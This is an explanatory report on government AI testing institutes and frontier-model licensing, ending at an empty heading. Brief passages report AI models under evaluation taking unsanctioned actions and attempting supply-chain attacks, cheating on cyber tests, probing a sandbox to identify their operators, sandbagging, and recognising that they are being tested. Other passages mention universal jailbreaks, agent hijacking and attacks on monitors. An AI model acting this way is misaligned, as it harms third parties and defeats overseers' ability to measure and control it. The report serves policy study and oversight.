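# Testing Frontier AI Models and Licensing Them: Two Roles for Government

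## Background: frontier models and what a government can do about them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at least as capable as the most advanced models of its time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering graduate-level chemistry questions. A government can set up a public body to test frontier models and report the results. It can also require developers, the companies and laboratories that train the models, to get a licence (permission from a public authority) before releasing one.

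Medicine shows the difference between testing and licensing. A laboratory can analyse a tablet and report that it contains twice the dose on the label. The report may embarrass the manufacturer and may end up in court, but the laboratory cannot take the tablet off the shelves. A medicines authority can keep it from reaching them, because the manufacturer may not sell the tablet until the authority agrees. The difference matters most when nobody is sure whether the tablet is safe, because the manufacturer can sell it while the laboratory is undecided but not while the authority is.

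Licensing also requires more legal authority than testing. A testing body can start work with a budget, some staff and the developers' consent, but a licence needs a statute. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, pointed out in June 2026 that a US president who wanted a mandatory permit for AI models would have to find the power in an existing law or persuade Congress to pass a new one. Some arrangements fall between testing and licensing. An authority may hold blocking power, which lets it stop or reverse a release that would otherwise be lawful without permission. Or developers may wait for official approval although no law requires it, a practice that critics call de facto licensing.

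### Which models count

The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, describes the frontier as a "moving relative benchmark". It names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear American leaders, and lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the other developers of frontier models. Under this relative definition, a model that led the field three years ago is no longer a frontier model, even though its capabilities haven't changed.

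In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early and detailed case for licensing, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues instead defined a frontier model by its potential danger. They meant a highly capable model, with broad training and many possible uses, that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they proposed have to begin before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise to write into law.

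Regulators who need a measurable criterion may use a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation above which rules apply. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. For example, a law might cover every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which Anderljung and colleagues said in 2023 was perhaps more than any model had used. The advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate the amount of computation before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

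But the computation used to train a model is only a proxy for its capability, and it has become a less accurate one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that recent gains came increasingly from refinement after the main training run and from extra computation while a model is in use. Distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, can also pass on capabilities with relatively little computation. A computation threshold is therefore more useful for deciding which models a regulator should examine than for judging which ones are dangerous.

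### From training to release

To build a frontier model, a developer buys or rents specialised chips, now tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and collects and filters an enormous amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model learns patterns from this data by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on selected examples and rewards good outputs, testing it between rounds until the results are satisfactory. Engineers then connect the finished model to other software, such as a chat interface, web access and content filters. Bengio and colleagues, who describe this sequence, note that the steps overlap in practice.

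The developer's own staff often use the model before anyone outside the company can. This internal use may last as long as the company likes. Release means making the model available outside the company, either as a service that runs on the company's computers or as weights to download. After release, the developer monitors how people use the model and updates it.

A government could inspect the work at any of these points and refuse permission at most of them. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) describes possible licences for hardware, training and deployment, and notes that a single licence could carry conditions for all three.

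| Step | Where a government could look | Where it could say no |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling the chips | Reports of large computing clusters; security inspections | Refuse a licence for the data centre |
| Training | Notice of large training runs; tests of unfinished versions | Refuse a licence to train, or attach conditions such as protection against theft |
| Testing before release | The developer's results; access for government testers | No separate decision here, though the results can inform a later one |
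| Internal use | Reports on what the model does inside the company and who oversees it | Only under a licence that covers development or internal use |
| Release | The risk assessment and the planned safeguards | Refuse a licence, or use blocking power |
| After release | Incident reports; continued testing | Revoke the licence or order the service offline |

Governments know least about how AI companies use their own models internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a 2026 paper, contrasts this with drug trials, where companies must submit protocols and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. An AI company that starts using a new model internally sends no comparable signal. Also, unlike an unsold drug sitting in a warehouse, an unreleased model may already be writing its developer's code.

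A licence required only for release would not cover a developer's internal use of a model. Anderljung and colleagues gave this as one reason to consider licensing development as well. They added that a model can be stolen before its release, and that developers may never intend to release some models. Lawmakers have so far done more to get information about models than to give governments the power to block them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as sources of a duty to make private periodic reports.

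### Evaluations, safeguards and open weights

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. One kind, the uplift study, measures how much a model improves people's performance on a task, such as planning a laboratory procedure. Researchers compare the results of volunteers who use the model with those of volunteers who have only internet search.

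Safeguards are measures meant to stop people from using a model in harmful ways, or to stop the model itself from acting harmfully. One example is a filter that detects and blocks requests for help with a chemical weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that attacks on safeguards have become harder, but users can still sometimes get a harmful answer by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

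Whoever decides whether to release a model has to weigh its dangers and its safeguards together. Even if evaluations show that a model has dangerous knowledge, the developer may be able to offer it with strong safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues expected that this middle course, between unrestricted release and no release, would often be the right one.

Taking a model out of use is much harder when it has open weights, meaning that the developer has published its parameters for anyone to download, as Meta has with its Llama models. Open weights let academics study a capable model and let small companies build on one cheaply. They also let users remove safeguards and run the model where nobody monitors it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Weights can also spread when a developer shares them only with selected users. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA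 model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. If an authority misjudges a model that runs as a service, it can still order the service offline, but it can only control open weights effectively before their release.

### The risks that proposals address

Most proposals for testing or licensing have four severe risks in view.

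- **Biological misuse:** a model could help someone without expert training to make a biological weapon, a possibility that several developers could not rule out in their own tests of new models in 2025.
- **Cyber misuse:** attackers can use models to find flaws in software and write malicious code, and criminals and state-linked groups already do.
- **Loss of control:** AI systems could come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it.
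- **Automated AI research:** developers increasingly use models to do AI research, which could speed up progress beyond the ability of outsiders to check it.

The evidence for these risks is uneven. There are documented cases of cyber misuse, whereas much of what researchers know about biological misuse comes from tests and expert judgement. The evidence on loss of control has changed quickly. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities needed for it. By August 2026, the Center for American Progress was citing numerous recent incidents of hacking by "rogue" models. Incidents that people discover and stop are not a permanent loss of control, but they make the risk more than hypothetical.

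Cost helps explain why the proposals focus on developers. Building a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars, but running a finished one is vastly cheaper, so far more people can misuse a frontier model than can build one. A regulator can monitor a handful of companies, but not all their users.

### From 2023 to 2026

Licensing first became prominent in 2023. Witnesses supported it at a US Senate hearing in May, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley later proposed a bipartisan framework that included licences for advanced models. Anderljung and colleagues proposed licensing the deployment of frontier models and perhaps their development, though they warned that licensing the models of the day could be too burdensome. Congress did not take up licensing. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute that year, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the United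 States set up a counterpart in the Commerce Department, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both could study models but not forbid their release. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 added reporting requirements for developers of the largest models, but President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office in January 2025. A Senate bill later in 2025, as reproduced on congress.wiki, would have combined the two roles by creating an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and fining developers at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without meeting its requirements.

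Licensing returned to the centre of policy in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before sharing them with other partners. One clause stated that the order's review provisions did not authorize mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, and the public lost access to them. The left-leaning Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, the latter in *What Should Be Done* (2026), both concluded that the country now had a de facto licensing system. By September Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would let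 the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Sanders and Casar went further in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposing to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a model review process in place. After the November elections gave Democrats an incoming majority in Congress, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) described the Sanders and Casar bill as gaining support, but it was unclear whether moderate Democrats would back it.

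## What public testing and research bodies do

A public testing body is a state organisation that evaluates AI models and does safety research but has no power to permit or forbid a model's release. It produces findings about particular models, methods that other testers can reuse, and advice for ministers and developers.

UK AISI and CAISI are the main examples. They do similar work, sometimes jointly, but the British institute has much more money and the American one has had trouble keeping a director.

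### The British and American institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute began as a government team called the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 2 November 2023, when the team was four months old, the UK government announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that it was making the team permanent. The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statute of its own. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the department gave it the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its three core functions were to evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research and pass information between governments, companies, researchers and the public.

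The AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, reported a team of two dozen researchers three months after its launch, and its technical staff had passed 30 by May 2024. The institute has reported funding of £66 million per financial year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. On 29 November 2026, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote a four-page letter directly to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published it the next day.

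CAISI is a research unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It took over from the US AI Safety Institute. In the Commerce Department's statement on the change, Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

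Under its current remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It helps industry develop voluntary standards. It also examines foreign models for foreign influence and for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a system misbehave. In addition, it represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, a task that has little to do with testing and no counterpart among the British institute's three functions.

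CAISI does all this with few people and little money. In *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, the grants website Granted AI put CAISI's operating budget at $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two years before. That is a small fraction of the British figure, even allowing for differences in what the two sums cover. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams, none of which was hiring.

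The centre's legal position is also weak. A commerce secretary can reshape it, as Lutnick did, because it is not written into law. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

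In November the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, ABC News, 2026). AP's sources also said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*AP sources*, PBS News, 2026). If the story is right, the damage is greater than it would be at a regulator, which could still refuse a licence even if it stopped publishing. A testing body that doesn't publish can influence only those who see its findings in private, and outsiders can't check whether politics has affected those findings.

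### What the institutes decline to promise

The British government stated the limits of its AI Safety Institute's role from the start. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". Its evaluations would not aim "to designate any particular AI system as 'safe'", and the institute would not "hold responsibility for any release decisions". The institute repeated these points in its 2024 account of its methods, calling itself "a secondary check" and adding that developers would receive its feedback "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy".

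The department said testing was needed because developers' own safety tests followed no common standard and outsiders could not verify the results. It also argued that only governments could run some national security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge. For example, a company that wants to know whether its model gives useful advice on a nerve agent may not have staff cleared to judge the answer. Some developers welcome the help. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, published by the transatlantic policy institute CEPA, quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calling third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem."

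The refusal to call a model safe reflects the state of the science. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute judged the field "too nascent" for independent evaluations to work as certification. Finding a dangerous ability in a test is strong evidence that the model has it, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since a better prompt, better tools or more computing time might have revealed it.

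The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, thought this modest role inadequate. *Safety first?*, which it published in 2024, argued that the approach was failing to provide appropriate assurance that AI systems were safe. The institute wanted systems assessed in the settings where people use them, in tests run with each sector's regulators, and it wanted new legal powers to replace voluntary cooperation. UK AISI had never offered that kind of assurance, so this is a criticism of the mandate that ministers gave it. The complaint continued after the government that set up UK AISI left office. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described UK AISI as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

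### An evaluation, step by step

Neither institute can require developers to hand over a model, so an evaluation before release starts with an agreement. CAISI's predecessor announced its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 (MeriTalk, *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*). They gave NIST access to major new models before and after public release. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also reports that the centre had renegotiated the older agreements to match the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. UK AISI has its own voluntary arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day that CAISI announced its own.

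The AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that it could not evaluate every release, so it selected models by the estimated risk that they had harmful capabilities. It based these estimates on proxies, such as the amount of training computation and how accessible the model would be, which it hoped to replace with something more rigorous.

Next the developer provides a version of the model. For example, the AI Security Institute tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for misalignment, the tendency to act against the intentions of developers or users, and published the results in November 2025. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers need such a version to find out what a model can do, because the ordinary version may refuse to answer. They also need the ordinary version to find out whether its safeguards would stop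 an attacker.

The CAISI agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies may take part. NIST announced no minimum period for testing under the agreements. The 30-day review in the June 2026 executive order is separate and also voluntary.

Testers usually run cheap tests before expensive ones. The AI Safety Institute described automated question sets as broad but shallow, useful mainly for showing where to look more closely. Experts then red-team the model, probing it by hand to test its knowledge and try to break its safeguards. An uplift study can follow. In agent evaluations, testers give the model software tools and a goal, and record how far it gets on its own.

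In 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' cyber abilities. Some tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to find hidden text. Others simulated a whole attack, carried out in many steps on a practice network called a cyber range. Early in the year, AISI ran seven models through two ranges it had built, which gave it a baseline for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview when that model arrived in the spring. Mythos Preview continued the earlier trend of improvement on the capture-the-flag challenges and improved significantly on the multi-step simulations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the simulations from start to finish.

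The difference between the two kinds of test matters for release decisions because a model that finishes a simulation has linked the steps of an attack itself, which a skilled person would still have to do for a model that solves isolated puzzles. Success on a practice network doesn't establish how well the model would do against a real one, whose owners may notice and respond.

Scores also depend on how testers run the test. The AI Security Institute found that raising the limit on how much computation an agent may use changed its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it could solve. A result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the limit. The institute also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so its staff can't rely on the final score and have to examine the record of what the model did. Some of those records are so long that the institute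 has written software called Transect to help people follow them.

Testing can itself be dangerous. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents under test at UK AISI took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and later examined why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people's systems depend on. By October it had changed the security of its test environment, though it said more work remained. The episode counts against assuming that a model is harmless until its release, because containment failed even though the institute was testing the model for possible dangers.

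After testing, the testers report to the developer, which may fix a weakness, add a filter, restrict who can use the model, or do nothing. NIST describes the result of its agreements as "voluntary product improvements". The public may learn much less. The AI Safety Institute said it would publish only a selection of results and keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could prepare a model for the test. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that remained unreleased.

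A developer that disagrees with the institute's findings can release the model anyway, without having to appeal, because the findings don't bind it. The institute can repeat the test, warn ministers or publish what it is allowed to, but ministers would need some other legal power to stop the release.

### Research that isn't tied to a release

Much of the institutes' work is not tied to a particular release. For example, they measure trends by giving similar tests to many models over several years. In an early British exercise, the accuracy of language models on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brought together two years of testing. By then, the institute had evaluated more than 30 models.

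For the AI Security Institute's inaugural report, red-teamers measured how long they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past a model's safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported "huge strides" in protection but also that every system tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. A safeguard that takes an expert many hours to defeat will still stop most casual users. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a single success could do. In February 2026 the institute introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which made the expert's work easier to imitate.

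How far open-weight models trail closed models, which run only as services, affects what any government can control. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute compared the cyber abilities of the two groups. Two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

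Taken at face value, the figures suggest that an ability found only in closed models today will be freely downloadable in about half a year. But they cover only two models and one field, which is too little evidence to be confident, and the gap may be different in biology. Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks, which is consistent with a persistent gap.

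In May the British institute reported that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete on their own had been doubling every few months. The doubling had become faster, and recent models had exceeded the earlier trends. The institute's later finding about computation limits complicates this result, since raising those limits also changes how fast models appear to improve. Models are clearly getting better at these tasks, but the measurement is too imprecise for a government to plan around an exact doubling time.

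The institutes also study testing methods. UK AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, as open source in 2024, so companies and universities can use the same tools as the government. It has compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. In April 2026 it placed an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to see what the agent could learn about its surroundings. Despite the precautions, the agent named the institute, identified one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research. A model that can discover that much may also recognise that it is being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

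Other projects look for protections that would still work after a model's weights are published. In October 2026 the British institute tested whether removing dangerous material from the data before training could protect open-weight models of proteins. The method was effective and selective in what it removed, but users could undo the protection in some cases by training the model further.

UK AISI also pays for research by others. By February 2026 its Alignment Project had chosen 60 projects on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, with total funding of £27 million. CAISI's research focuses more on practical security and measurement. NIST lists work on agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes over an AI agent by planting instructions in material it reads, and studies of how much AI raises productivity in real workplaces. It turns some of this work into guidelines for industry and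 government agencies, which are voluntary for companies.

### What voluntary access leaves out

Sometimes testers get a model too late to affect its release. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and NIST lists an assessment of the published model among CAISI's work. American companies can still learn about security flaws from such an assessment, and officials can learn how far Chinese developers have advanced. CAISI's agreements, all with American companies as of May 2026, don't give it access to foreign developers' unreleased models.

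Access can also be incomplete. UK AISI tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, and a developer can keep changing a model after handing over a snapshot. The results then apply to the released model only to the extent that the two versions behave alike. NIST wrote that developers "frequently" supply versions with weaker safeguards, so they may not always do so. Developers sometimes cooperate on tests of more than the model itself. In July 2026 UK AISI described attacking, with frontier developers' cooperation, the monitors those companies use internally to watch their own AI systems.

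A developer may also not take part at all. Between August 2024 and May 2026, CAISI and its predecessor had announced testing agreements with only two frontier developers. For those 21 months, the American testers had no announced right to see models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI before the public did. This doesn't show that the three companies had refused, since talks may have taken a long time. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the original agreements neither covered all frontier companies nor provided for public transparency about the tests. It warned that the voluntary review in the June executive order could have similar gaps if major developers declined to participate.

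Dependence on consent might also make testers reluctant to embarrass the companies that supply the models. The British record offers some evidence against this. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, a model from its long-standing partner OpenAI, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. But outsiders cannot tell how many unflattering results went unpublished, and a developer that took offence would be entitled to withhold its next model.

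## What a licence is and how licensing would work

A licensing law would make it unlawful to release a model without permission, so a developer could no longer withhold a model from the testers and release it anyway. This prohibition is the first part of a licence, and the other parts depend on it.

A driving licence shows the other parts. The burden of proof is on the learner, who has to pass a test. The licence may carry a condition, such as wearing glasses, and a court can suspend it or take it away. An AI developer would likewise have to show that it met the requirements for a licence, so missing evidence would count against it. The authority could approve a model on conditions, such as offering it only as a service and keeping a filter for questions about pathogens switched on. It could suspend or revoke the licence if the company broke those conditions or if the model proved more dangerous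 than it had appeared in tests.

Official names vary. A preclearance or a permit is also a licence if releasing a model without it is unlawful.

Licensing laws can differ in what the applicant has to show. A lenient law might require only that the company run a testing programme, while a strict one might require proof that the model is safe enough to release. Under the lenient law, a company could test its model thoroughly, find something alarming and still get a licence.

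### Requirements that are not licences

People sometimes describe weaker requirements as licensing. The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representative Lori Trahan, includes several of them. The July version applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

Registration puts a developer on an official list. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill would create a public registry of the larger frontier developers and require them to disclose their ultimate owners. A company would not have to prove its models safe to register. Notification requires a developer to tell the authority about an event. The same bill would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days in an earlier draft.

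Certification is a finding, often by a private body, that a company or product meets a standard. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) describes a bill under which large developers would need a certificate of compliance with a safety framework they had chosen themselves. An independent verification organisation would audit very large developers, meaning that it would examine how they work from the outside and judge whether their internal safety practices were adequate. The bill would require the auditor, not the developer, to hold a licence.

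Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a new federal ground for lawsuits, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The prospect of a lawsuit may make a developer more careful, but liability doesn't require an official to approve a model before its release.

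A power to block models comes closest to a licence. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or deployment of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. But releasing the model would be lawful until the Secretary found that it presented such a risk.

### Licensing a company, a training run, internal use or a release

Lawmakers who want a licence have to decide what needs one. A developer licence covers the company, much as a banking licence covers a bank. The authority would examine the company's security, management and record. If the company had hidden an earlier incident, the authority could withdraw permission for all its models at once, which it could not do by reviewing them one at a time. But a careful company can still train a model that turns out more capable than expected, and a developer licence alone would let it release that model.

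A training licence covers one large training run and is issued before the model exists. The authority can't yet know what the model will be able to do, so it has to judge the developer's precautions. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that applicants might have to protect their models from theft, keep a register of incidents and assess the risks before each new run. The authority could stop a run in a badly secured data centre. Smith warns that a competing country could readily steal a model from such a place.

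Licensing at such an early stage has precedents. In the United States, builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate to test them. Most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins have to register with the government, assess their security and admit inspectors.

A licence for internal use would apply after training, before the developer used the model in its own work. It would matter most for models that the developer never plans to sell, such as one that does AI research or one whose inventions the company sells. A release licence would not cover such a model, and a training licence would come before anyone knew what the model could do. Because a developer has to run a model to test it, the law would have to specify how much use requires permission, perhaps by the number of copies running or by their access to the company's own code.

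A release licence covers the finished model and how the developer plans to offer it. An authority can weigh the model's measured abilities against its actual safeguards only at the release stage. The authority could let a company run a model as a service but not publish its weights.

In Smith's example, Microsoft would get a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would get another to train a model there and apply for a third before offering the model to customers. Smith's simpler alternative is a single release licence that includes conditions on how the model was trained. A company that trained carelessly would then risk having nothing to sell, which is a strong deterrent, but the licence would not cover stolen or unreleased models.

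### How the US drug regulator approves a medicine

Many proposals for AI licences are modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2023 the scientist Gary Marcus asked Congress for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" for AI. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine how well that idea would work. They call the FDA's method approval regulation, and define it as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test a product before going further, then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may proceed. The regime must include both the tests and a veto based on them, so a law that only requires testing doesn't qualify.

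A company tests a new drug on animals first. Before testing it on people, the company must get Investigational New Drug status for it from the FDA, so the agency knows about the drug long before anyone can buy it. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity in people who don't have the disease. Phase II and III trials test safety and effectiveness in patients. The agency follows the trials on roughly the same schedule as the company, though in less detail.

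The company then submits a new drug application, a large file of trial results and other data such as manufacturing records. The FDA uses it to decide whether the company may market the drug. After approval, the agency often orders further trials, known as Phase IV. It also inspects factories and collects reports of adverse events, and it can change the drug's label or remove the drug from the market.

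Carpenter and Ezell note that the trials cost companies much more than the agency's decision does. The agency usually wants more evidence than a company would gather on its own, so the company tests more. The company also has a reason to behave well between applications, because the newest drugs make the most profit and a company with several in development will need the same agency's approval again. Frontier developers would probably feel similar pressure, since they replace their models quickly.

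The regulator has less success after approval. Companies made 85 commitments to do further studies of drugs approved in 2008, according to a study that Carpenter and Ezell cite. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 and submitted another 8 for review. This suggests that an AI authority should be wary of granting a licence in return for a developer's promise to do safety work later.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

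The licensing authority would have to decide when a modified AI model needs a new licence, and whether incident reports about one version apply to another. The FDA can pool data from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. But a company that builds on an AI model can train it further or connect it to new tools, and either change can alter the risk. That company may also know much less about the model than the original developer does.

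Carpenter and Ezell's deeper objection is that nobody knows whether regulators can assign usable probabilities to the harms of AI, and some of those harms may be ones that nobody has imagined. Drug regulators, by contrast, know that many medicines strain the liver, how to measure the damage and how to estimate its probability. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that regulators run on banks. Such tests existed before the 2008 financial crisis, but they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

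Enforcement would also be difficult. Carpenter and Ezell point out that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. CAISI, with its small budget, could not supervise AI developers on that scale. A regulator also has to detect violations. Insurers and doctors help to keep unapproved medicines out of ordinary care, but AI has no equivalent network. The nearest substitute may be the enormous data centres that frontier training needs, since their chips and electricity use are hard to hide. That substitute would fail if training became much cheaper or moved to a country with weaker rules.

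Carpenter and Ezell consider two of these problems the most serious: requirements for tests and limits on development are hard to enforce, and there are no established indicators of catastrophic risk. They stress that they have not shown approval regulation to be impossible. The lack of indicators is a smaller problem than when they wrote in 2024, because testing has improved, as UK AISI's simulated cyberattacks show. But it remains a problem because those simulations produce scores, whereas a drug trial counts actual injuries.

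Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulators can borrow from the way the FDA developed. The 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but gave it no veto over new ones. Review before marketing came in the 1930s, after regulatory crises and advances in pharmacology and statistics. Congress did not require proof that a drug was effective until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that AI regulators could similarly use lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, to learn which models to cover and which tests are informative.

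Drug regulators also learned to use surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for the outcome people care about. In some fields the FDA now approves most or all new drugs on such evidence, for example tumour growth instead of patient survival. An AI authority might treat success in a simulated attack as a surrogate for real damage, but it would first need evidence that one predicts the other.

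The FDA took most of a century to get this far. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning gradually is a poor plan if the worst harm comes early and is hard to recover from. Their history is therefore a stronger argument for starting to collect evidence now than for waiting to license until the evidence is complete.

### The 2023 proposals

Anderljung and colleagues proposed that a developer should have to show that it meets a set of safety standards to get and keep a licence to deploy a model. The developer would have to assess whether the model has dangerous capabilities and how controllable it is, let outside experts examine it, restrict its use according to the assessed risk, and repeat the assessment when important new information appeared. They took no position on which agency should decide.

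Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley were more specific about the agency. Their September 2023 framework, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), called for an independent oversight body that would license companies and could audit applicants. Licensing would cover developers of "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The body's staff would have to follow strong conflict-of-interest rules.

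To get a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting incidents. The framework did not require a model to do well in the tests, though the oversight body might have added such a rule later. The framework was an outline, and it also left out a compute threshold, a time limit for decisions, a standard of proof and a right of appeal.

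### A compulsory test without a pass mark

In September 2025 the same two senators introduced a bill that was more detailed but contained no licence. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of these systems would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system, or publish its weights, without complying.

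The minimum fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million over a year, and the bill states no maximum.

The bill requires a developer to take part in the tests but not to pass them. The Department of Energy sends the developer a report on the risks it has found, but no provision lets the Secretary forbid deployment because of the results. Because the bill includes no decision to approve or refuse a model, it has no standard of proof and no appeal. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the bill would keep a model from consumers until it met "required safety criteria", but the bill contains no such criteria.

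The bill also sets no deadline for finishing the tests and doesn't define participation. If the Secretary decided that a developer had not fully participated until the tests were over, a slow test could keep a model off the market indefinitely. The developer would in effect need permission to release the model, but without the protections that a well-drafted licensing law would give applicants.

The bill leaves licensing for Congress to consider later. The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the programme and 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This is close to the gradual learning that Carpenter and Ezell describe, but one provision works against it. The Secretary could propose a better definition than the 10²⁶ threshold, but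 Congress would have to pass a joint resolution before it took effect. The threshold might therefore stay in force long after it had stopped identifying the most capable models.

### ControlAI's three licences

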